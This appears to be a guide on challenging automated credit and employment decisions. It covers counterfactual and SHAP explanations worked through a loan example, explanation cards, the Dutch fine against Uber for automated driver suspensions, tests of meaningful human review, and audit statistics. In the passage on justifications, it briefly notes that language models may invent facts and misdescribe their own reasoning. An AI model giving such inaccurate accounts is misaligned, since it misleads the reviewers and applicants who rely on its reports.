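3. If he hears nothing, he complains to the data protection authority where he lives or works, or where the breach took place. He attaches the request and proof that he sent it. The authority can order the firm to answer and can fine it. Tomas can also take the firm to court, with or without a complaint.
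4. If the authority gives him no news of his complaint within three months, he can take the authority to court.

He can claim compensation too, but he must prove that the breach caused him damage. A missing letter alone won't do.

In the meantime he can ask the bank for an explanation and a review under the consumer credit rules. This may be quicker because those rules apply regardless of who made the decision. An American applicant could complain to the lender's federal regulator or sue within five years. In Colorado, anyone relying on the new law would have to write to the attorney general.

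CK did nearly all of this and won, but still had to sue again because nobody had specified what the agency must disclose. Tomas should ask the authority for an order that lists the items he needs and sets a deadline for each. An order to "disclose the entries that lowered the score, their sources and the score without them, within 14 days" would be much harder to ignore than an order to provide meaningful information.

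## Testing whether an explanation can support a challenge

In CK's case, the Court of Justice suggested telling a refused applicant how far different data would have changed the result. A lender with a short scoring rule can work this out by hand. If the model is too complex for that, the lender can run a second program that probes the finished model and explains an output after it has been produced, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Several papers from 2026 conclude that these explanations seldom give someone enough to get a decision reversed, although researchers have often defended them as a way to help people challenge decisions.

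### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose Marta applies for a loan. The lender's score is her yearly income in thousands of euros, minus 10 for each missed payment on her credit record, and she needs 25 to qualify. She earns €30,000 and her record shows one missed payment, so she scores 20 and the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed it for automated decisions in 2017. In its standard form, a program looks for the smallest change that flips the result:

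> minimise ‖δ‖, subject to c(x + δ) ≠ c(x)

Here x is Marta's data, c is the lender's decision, δ is the change to her data and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. For Marta, the search goes like this:

1. The program starts from her recorded data, which led to a refusal.
2. It changes the inputs and recalculates. An income of €34,000 gives 24 points, still a refusal, and €35,000 gives 25, an approval. Deleting the missed payment gives 30, also an approval.
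3. It measures the changes that worked and reports the smallest.

The third step needs a common scale for euros and missed payments, and whoever chooses that scale can decide which explanation Marta gets. If income is counted in thousands of euros, the pay rise is a change of 5 and removing one missed payment is a change of 1, so the lender would tell Marta about the missed payment because it is the smaller change. The lender might instead divide each change by how much applicants typically differ, say €15,000 in income and half a missed payment. The pay rise then becomes a change of one third and the missed payment a change of 2, so the lender would tell her about her income.

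SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The contribution of input j is:

> φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(J ∪ {j}) − s(J) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The term s(J) is the score when the inputs in J take Marta's values and the rest take a comparison applicant's values. The formula switches the inputs to Marta's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score from switching input j.

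Two inputs have only two possible orders. Suppose the comparison applicant, or baseline, earns €40,000 and has no missed payments, and so scores 40.

| Order | Baseline | After one change | After both | Due to income | Due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 | 30 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Missed payment first | 40 | 30 | 20 | −10 | −10 |

Each input contributes −10, and together they account for the 20 points between Marta and the baseline. The order of the inputs makes no difference here because the score adds its parts. It would matter if the lender subtracted 6 more points from anyone who had a missed payment and earned under €35,000. Marta would then score 14, the extra 6 points would count towards whichever input came second, and each input's average contribution would be −13.

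The baseline affects the result too. If the lender compares Marta with someone who also earns €30,000 but has no missed payments, her income contributes nothing and the missed payment accounts for the whole gap. SHAP usually averages over many applicants instead of using one, but the result still depends on who they are.

Now suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Marta should have scored 30 and received the loan. Both methods still correctly describe what the program did with the record, but neither reveals that the record is wrong. The −10 would look the same if the payment were hers. If the lender tells her to earn €5,000 more, she will be making up for someone else's missed payment. Hearing that she would have qualified without the missed payment helps her, but only because she knows she never missed one.

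### Adapting to a decision or contesting it

The pay rise and the deleted payment both reverse the decision, but they suit different purposes. The pay rise is useful for what the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call recourse, which means accepting the refusal and getting a better result next time. The deleted payment is useful for contesting the decision, which assumes that something was wrong with it. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question of justification, which experts have to settle by testing the model on many people.

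Someone alleging discrimination usually needs to know about traits she can't change, such as her race or age. A program built to advise people on recourse will leave these out because it covers only things they can change, such as their savings. Testing the traits one by one may not be enough. Huang and Grote describe an applicant who would still have been rejected if only her race or only her gender had been different, but would have got an interview as a white man. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of traits. A firm that fears a lawsuit also has a reason to pick a harmless explanation from the many true ones.

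Even the right counterfactual may be only part of a case. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skill service jobs, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. To blame the tests, he would need to show that a better result would have got him an interview, that his illness had lowered his result, and that the illness had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant given the same explanation might have none.

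Counterfactual explanations are an especially poor way to find wrong data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake if the explanation mentioned that ratio, but it might mention something else. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking whether everything is correct. That check would have revealed the stranger's missed payment in Marta's file without any explanation of the model.

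### What an explanation proves about the model

Marta's counterfactual tells her that €35,000 would have been enough, but she can't conclude from it that she would also qualify at €36,000 unless she already knows something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026).

The test begins with all the models that Marta considers possible. Learning her own score rules some of them out. The explanation is informative if it further narrows the ways the model could treat a random sample of other applicants. This is an easy standard to meet, because revealing only a little about people very similar to her is enough.

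Many explanations still cannot support a challenge. The results depend on the kind of explanation and on what the recipient knows about the model. Several of the results concern decision trees, models that reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path to an output.

| Explanation | Informative if she knows that | Uninformative if she knows only that |
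|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual that may not be the nearest | The model is a tree of limited depth | The model is a tree of any depth, or that its score changes without jumps |
| A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | The model is a tree of any depth, or that its score changes without jumps | No such case among the models studied |
| SHAP values | The model is a tree of limited depth | The model is a tree of any depth |

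The proofs rely on the fact that someone could alter a complex model in tiny regions to produce the same explanation for Marta without changing its results for anyone in the sample. She therefore can't use the explanation to rule out any pattern of results for those people. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a complex enough model can satisfy them all. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest avoids the problem, because the model must also refuse everyone closer to Marta than the counterfactual is. But the programs lenders can use find a nearby change by trial and error and can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

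How much Marta can learn from an explanation depends heavily on what she already knows about the model. If she knows that the lender adds up weighted inputs, she can work out the entire rule from the SHAP values and the baseline. Earning €10,000 less lowered her score by 10 points, so each thousand euros adds one point, and a missed payment subtracts 10. If she knows nothing about the model, she can't rule out that it would approve her at €35,000 and refuse her at €36,000.

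The theorems cover data in tables, such as credit records, and not text or images. They also concern only what Marta can conclude with certainty. A borrower who thinks lenders rarely use such erratic models may reasonably make a good guess, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions based on probability to later work. They don't call the explanations useless, since a developer hunting for bugs can act on a hint and check it, but Marta usually can't check. The theorems apply even to an honest lender that calculates everything perfectly, so better behaviour by the lender would not remove the problem.

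Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König reach a related result in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, which is that an explanation can look suspicious even when the decision is correct. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and the model's estimates may well be wrong for some people like her. But most models are wrong about somebody, and the refusal could still be correct. If a nearly identical applicant gets the loan, the lender's mistake may have been to approve that person. Sometimes neither decision is a mistake, as when a lender approves an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old who can't legally sign the contract.

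The two papers on contesting decisions differ on how useful an explanation can be, partly because they set different tests. Huang and Grote ask whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. Marta's counterfactual about the missed payment, together with her denial that she missed one, should be enough for a review, but to get the decision reversed she needs proof that the missed payment isn't hers.

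### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to change its decision. The first is evidence that the data was wrong. If Marta proves that the payment belongs to someone else, and the same model approves her once the lender corrects the record, the refusal is no longer justified. This assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute that.

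The second is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices while building a model, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a lender could have built any of 100 such models, of which 35 would approve an applicant and 65 would refuse her. If she deserves the loan, 65 of them are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 35 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. That is a good reason for a person to look at her file, though it doesn't prove that the lender should approve her.

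The third is relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. A loan applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. A student flagged for cheating by software might have dated drafts of her essay. More evidence should, on average, reduce mistakes if the lender uses it well. But the lender's model has no input for a job contract, so a person has to decide how much it should count.

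The applicant needs different help for each kind:

| Ground for the challenge | What the applicant has to show | What the lender has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The correct facts, and that they change the result | The data used, its sources and a recalculation |
| Equally good models disagree | That a substantial share would have approved her | Results from a random selection of those models |
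| Missing evidence | That the new fact makes repayment more likely | A person who can consider it and change the decision |

For the recalculation, Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants try a limited number of alternative inputs in the model. Marta could remove the missed payment and see the new score. They argue that a broad reading of the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. But the judgment in CK's case doesn't require a lender to let applicants experiment with its model.

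Huang and Grote propose something similar, in which the applicant chooses the questions so that the firm can't select only harmless answers. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Many applicants also won't know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it mattered for a personality test. Huang and Grote would therefore offer applicants a case worker who knows the law, the field and the model well enough to know what to ask.

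Both proposals cost money. Training many models to measure how often they disagree is expensive, and each model has to meet the same fairness standards as the one in use. People with more education and free time may also benefit more from asking questions and learn to game the model. A lender could begin with the cheapest measures, showing applicants their data and recalculating the score whenever someone proves that an entry is wrong.

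### Giving reasons for the decision

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that consumers need a justification of the decision more than an explanation of the model. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. An appeal court can then examine whether the argument holds. A judge who relies on an expert's opinion still has to give reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should do the same.

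He has some evidence that technical explanations confuse people outside computer science. In his earlier research, lawyers looked at documents in which a program had highlighted the passages that most influenced its classification. They weren't sure what to make of the highlighting because they were used to facts and arguments. Tax lawyers had similar difficulties. These studies only tested lawyers, so they don't show how a borrower would understand a sentence such as "without the missed payment, you would have qualified".

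Górski uses guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board to set out what a justification should contain. Under these guidelines, a firm should explain what kinds of data it used and why they are relevant, how it built a profile of the person, and how it used the profile in the decision. Marta's lender would have to explain why one missed payment should count as much as €10,000 of income. SHAP would give her the 10 points but not the reason for them. The lender might answer that borrowers with a missed payment have defaulted far more often, and she could then ask for the figures.

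A justification can also be false, and unlike a judge's reasons, it may never come before an appeal court. A reviewer still needs the log and the model to check whether the stated reasons are the ones that affected the decision. Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justifications, within logical rules written by experts, but he warns that it may invent facts. Language models can give inaccurate accounts even of their own reasoning. Staff would therefore need to check each draft against the calculation before sending it.

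### Explanation cards

Much the same team that proved the limits of post-hoc explanations has proposed addressing them by attaching a card to each explanation that states in ordinary language what the recipient can safely conclude from it (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). The firm, which has access to the model, would have to work this out before sending the explanation.

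In the paper's example, a 32-year-old earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and would qualify for a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the model will still approve her when she is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 won't count against her. With a complex model, either assumption may be false. To write the card, the lender looks for a range of ages, incomes and balances within which the advice holds, and includes that range on the card. If the range is tiny, the lender uses the card to warn her not to rely on the advice.

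Their sample card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks, with the caveat that this works only as long as she doesn't open a current account. Without the card, she might have opened a savings account and a current account on the same day and been refused again.

A second card is for a doctor using SHAP to examine a model's prediction of heart disease. In one example, a patient's predicted risk falls with age, although the doctor might think it rises because the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients. The risk falls because age also alters the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card shows how much the prediction could change if only the patient's age changed. A wide range means that the SHAP values are a poor guide.

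For Marta, a card might read:

> You scored 20 and needed 25. You qualify with an income of at least €35,000 if you have one missed payment, or at least €25,000 if you have none. Nothing else affects the score. A credit agency reported the missed payment on 3 March, and we have not checked that it is yours. If you tell us it isn't, we will recalculate your score.

The first paragraph follows the proposal of Günther and colleagues, whose cards describe how the model behaves but not where its data came from. The second paragraph adds the source of the data, and Marta needs that paragraph more.

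They suggest the cards could help companies meet the AI Act's duties to explain high-risk systems to deployers and to the people affected. They haven't yet tested whether people understand the cards or make fewer mistakes with them. The card for doctors, with its plots and error ranges, is much harder to read than the one for borrowers. The recipient also has to trust the firm's calculations, although a regulator with access to the model could test a sample of the stated ranges.

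### Simple models from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using complex models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She prefers interpretable models, which people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of points.

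Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful data, such as credit records, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. She is responding to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, whereas post-hoc methods work with any model and so don't require giving up accuracy. A lender can test her claim before it buys anything by training both kinds of model on its own past loans and comparing the errors. If the complex model is only slightly better, the lender has to decide whether the gain justifies making decisions that are harder to challenge.

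The theorems about informative explanations partly support Rudin, because they show that explanations become more useful when the model is simple and the recipient knows this. Marta's lender could print its whole rule in the refusal letter. She could then replace the missed payment with a zero and calculate her correct score of 30 herself.

Printing the rule also helps competitors copy it and applicants plan around it. Models that researchers call interpretable can still be hard for most people to follow. A formula with 40 weighted inputs, for example, would mean little to most borrowers. Górski notes that banks often choose simple models that are accurate enough, but mainly so that their own specialists can understand and improve them. A simple model can also still use wrong data, as the very simple one in Marta's case did.

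### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A company that keeps a complex model still has to choose a method of explaining it. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues (2024) reviewed several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check advice before relying on it. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties and that existing methods don't fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly on the correctness of their explanations and on how confident anyone can be in them.

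In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as naming only the inputs that mattered, giving similar explanations for similar cases, and being brief. A lawyer on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

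For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. Anchors, which looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same decision, scored 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, also gets 0.67 under the formula. DiCE rates well for naming inputs that matter and for brevity, but gets the lowest mark for stability because it may produce different counterfactuals each time it runs.

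These numbers are less precise than they look. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. The ranking held when they slightly changed the weight of each legal requirement, but they did not test changes to the ratings themselves. SHAP has the top rating of 5 both for leaving out inputs that don't matter and for including those that do. If both ratings were 3, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. SHAP also gets 4 out of 5 for stability, although the work on explanation cards found neighbouring patients whose SHAP values for age had opposite signs.

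Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and recommend using the scores to pick promising methods. A high score also doesn't show that someone can contest a decision. For example, SHAP would accurately show Marta how a stranger's missed payment lowered her score. The comparison also leaves out simple models that a lender uses directly, so it can help a lender choose among ten ways of explaining a complex model, but not decide whether a complex model is needed.

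## Making sure human review can change the decision

Marta's proof that the missed payment belongs to someone else will help her only if a person at the lender reads it and can reverse the refusal. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that the company had made some decisions about drivers without involving such a person.

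### Drivers suspended by software

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' trips and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, persistently low ones to permanent removal. Drivers can't earn anything through Uber without an account. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches of the GDPR. Uber made fully automated decisions with serious effects, which Article 22 restricts, and told drivers too little about them, which breached Article 13.

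The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took complaints from 171 French Uber drivers to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. Under the GDPR, the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL helped analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

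Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

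The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and the AP has not published a total. The size of the fine depends heavily on the size of the company. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. The drivers receive none of this money, and a Swiss group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

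Good records should show whether anyone reviewed the permanent removals. The temporary suspensions are harder for Uber to defend, because even a short one stops a driver's income before anyone has looked at his case. According to a government letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), the AP sees no need for a special law on software that selects people for checks if the consequences follow only after meaningful human review. On that reasoning, Uber's software could flag a driver as long as he kept working until someone had examined the flag. A company worried about fraud could hold back the disputed fare in the meantime.

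### Two reviewers in Kraków

An earlier case against Uber was less clear-cut because Uber did have reviewers. Four drivers had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and its protocols required them to consider other facts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places this team in Kraków.

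On 4 April 2023 the court held that three of the four decisions were still fully automated. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had asked the three drivers for their account of events. The reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the judgment quoted by Fountain Court. The fourth driver had been interviewed before he lost his account, which the court accepted as plausible evidence that a person had really been involved.

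A company's protocol is weak evidence that human review can change a decision unless there are also records of what the reviewers did in each case. An interview is better evidence, though an interviewer can still ignore everything she hears.

### What the two laws require

Article 22's restriction on fully automated decisions doesn't apply if a human meaningfully reviews the decision before it takes effect. Where the law does allow full automation, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

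Under European guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Article 22 may still apply to the credit score itself, even if the bank's review is real, as the SCHUFA judgment showed.

The Amsterdam court also decided that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The reading also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer improves the decisions.

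Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also allow these people to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people who have training and enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require that person to be present.

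The two laws can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same system. A bank's software could have a well-designed override button, as Article 14 requires, but the bank would still be making fully automated decisions under Article 22 if its staff never considered using it.

### Five checks

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations, as a draft and finalised it that July. Its questions and the requirements of Article 14 suggest five checks.

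| Check | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer reverse a result without a manager's permission? | Past reversals, and what happened to the staff who made them |
| Time | How long does she have for each case? | The times at which she opened and closed each file |
| Information | What does she know that the software doesn't? | A copy of her screen; notes of calls to the people affected |
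| Training | Does she know what kinds of mistakes the software makes? | Her results on test cases that contain errors |
| Overrides | How often does she disagree, and why? | A log of reversals with reasons |

Reviewers with formal authority to change a decision may be unable to do so in practice. In one of the AP's examples, a manager sees that monitoring software has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change the entry. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks whether reviewers can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking outside a list of approved exceptions. Leila would need a manager who could do both.

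The AP doesn't set a minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision. But a simple calculation can show when a workload is impossible. Someone who must clear 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which isn't enough to phone a driver about a detour.

The reviewer also needs information beyond the score. The AP describes a warehouse worker whom software flags for clocking in late on a day he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only the clocking-in times would probably agree with the software. If she cannot consider anything else, the decision may still count as fully automated.

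The AP cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train its reviewers so that they don't accept results uncritically. But recording overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. Advisers in Polish job centres rarely corrected their profiling software, partly because a trainer had warned them that they would have to explain themselves if they did.

### How well people supervise software

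In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that, on the available evidence, people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may even make matters worse, because an agency that would hesitate to use a flawed system on its own feels safe using it with a person in charge. Green based his conclusions on existing research, not a new experiment.

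Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias in 27 radiologists, who each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The 46% is imprecise because that group had only five members, but expertise didn't protect them fully.

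Seeing a risk score can also make people give more weight to risk. Green and Chen (2021) found this effect when 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. The shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced the aid participants granted by 8.3% in the loan cases. Officials may behave differently. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

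Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful where she has information the software lacks, such as why a road was closed on the night of a suspicious detour.

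### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had relied on a misleading light that somebody else had designed.

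In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

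The driver was at fault, but the case shows that the nearest person can be the only one to face criminal punishment even when a company's choices contributed to a death. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a useful test, which is whether responsibility can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The driver could have braked, but she couldn't restore the emergency braking or improve the software.

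An office reviewer with two minutes per file is in a similar position. If she approves a wrongful suspension, her name is in the log, but the name of the manager who set her target may not be. The AP's guide cites researchers who warn that reviewers can take the blame for a bad design or for the decision to use the software at all. The log should therefore also show who set the workload and what the reviewer could see. The AP would let organisations check the quality of reviewers' work but not punish reviewers for mistakes.

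### Whether better design solves the problem

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from badly designed screens, poor training and impossible workloads, which an organisation can change. The AP suggests that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the software's result, and that the screen show a specific reason for suspicion instead of a red risk score. It also suggests that managers mix in randomly chosen cases that the software hadn't flagged, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious.

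Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from AI. Designs that made participants think before accepting a suggestion, for example by having them decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they disliked the designs that helped them most, so a company under pressure to clear files would be tempted to remove such a feature.

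*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. None of the methods tested had an overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. In the second study, participants who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Giving reviewers more time for each file may therefore not improve the review.

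Dividing the review work may help more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring tool that transcribes what applicants say and then evaluates them. The transcription makes more mistakes for some groups of applicants than others. A recruiter can ignore the evaluation and judge an applicant herself, but she can't tell from one garbled transcript that a whole group is at a disadvantage. A second team therefore monitors the system as a whole and can switch off the evaluation. Compliance staff can do the same and propose a fix.

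Meaningful review costs money. Reviewing 1,000 flags a month takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, roughly a part-time job, and 333 hours at twenty minutes each, roughly two full-time jobs. It may also be impossible for some systems. In responses summarised in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, organisations told the AP that meaningful review becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes nobody can understand.

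Better design can reduce the problem, but an organisation can only know whether it has by testing its own reviewers. Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a public process. Private companies could at least test their reviewers before launch, and abandon the software or limit it to minor decisions if the reviewers miss too many errors.

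### Overturning the wrong 5%

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of results that reviewers reverse. It can only be a starting point for further investigation, which is how the AP treats it.

Suppose that in one month a ride-hailing company's software proposes suspending 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 60 of them are innocent. Two teams of reviewers each examine all 1,000 cases, and each team overturns 5% of them.

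| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed suspensions overturned | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent drivers among those 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Guilty drivers among those 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Innocent drivers still suspended | 55 | 15 |
| Total mistakes after review | 100 | 20 |

Both teams have the authority to overrule the software, and they use it at the same rate. Without any review, the company would have made 60 mistakes. Team B reduces that number to 20, while Team A increases it to 100, only slightly fewer than the 104 expected from overturning 50 cases at random. Team A might be reinstating drivers who write long, polite messages, while Team B might be checking the route against a map of road closures.

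A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output.

To tell the teams apart, the company needs to know which decisions were right. For each team, it could have an experienced investigator recheck all 50 overturned cases and a random 300 of the 950 upheld cases, without seeing the software's result or the team's decision. She should find about 17 innocent drivers in Team A's sample and about 5 in Team B's. The company could also plant errors, as the AP suggests. If it added 20 false accusations to the files, Team A would probably catch one or two and Team B about 15.

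The AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software, so the company should tell reviewers about the tests in advance and look first for faults in the process. If Team A has never had access to the map of road closures, the company should provide it before blaming anyone for the 55 innocent drivers.

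## Commissioning and reading an audit

The ride-hailing company could find Team A's mistakes because it owned the files and chose to recheck them. Its drivers have little reason to trust the result unless someone independent repeats the work. An auditor compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with criteria set in advance. Whoever commissions the audit has to decide which claim to test, which standard to test it against, who will do the testing, what access they will have, when they will do it, and who will receive the result. A reader needs to know all six decisions before relying on the conclusion.

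### The claim and the burden of proof

An auditor can test whether the garden-centre chain's screening software is fair to women only after somebody defines "fair". The criterion could be that men and women reach the cut-off of 60 at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls for every criterion to be precise enough for an auditor to decide whether the system meets it. This kind of audit has to reach a verdict, whereas an impact assessment can end with a list of risks.

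Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write such a requirement as a function g, which is zero or negative when the software f complies. For the chain it would be:

> g(f) = |men's pass rate − women's pass rate| − 0.05

The auditor usually sees only a sample of applicants, so she has to decide what to presume when the evidence is weak. If she presumes that the software complies, the vendor passes unless the data show otherwise, so it has a reason to supply as little data as possible. If she presumes that it doesn't comply, the vendor has to supply enough data to change her mind. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in court, and point out that New York City's rules on hiring software don't specify which presumption to use. A statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance and finds "no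 significant difference" has not shown that the software is fair.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the software really passes 50% of men and 40% of women. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting this one. The number of people she needs in each group is:

> n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

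Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.960 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 men and 385 women. The same method gives her chances with other samples:

| Real pass rates | Applicants | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 men, 385 women | 80% |
| 50% and 40% | 50 men, 50 women | 17% |
| 50% and 40% | 1,000 men, 40 women | 24% |
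| 50% and 45% | 385 men, 385 women | 28% |

An audit of a small employer with 50 applicants in each group would miss a ten-point gap between men's and women's pass rates about five times in six. If the auditor observed pass rates of 50% for men and 40% for women, the 95% confidence interval would run from 29 points in men's favour to 9 points in women's. If the presumption were reversed and the employer had to prove that the gap was under 10 points, it would fail even if both groups passed at exactly 50%, because the margin of error for that test would be about 16 points.

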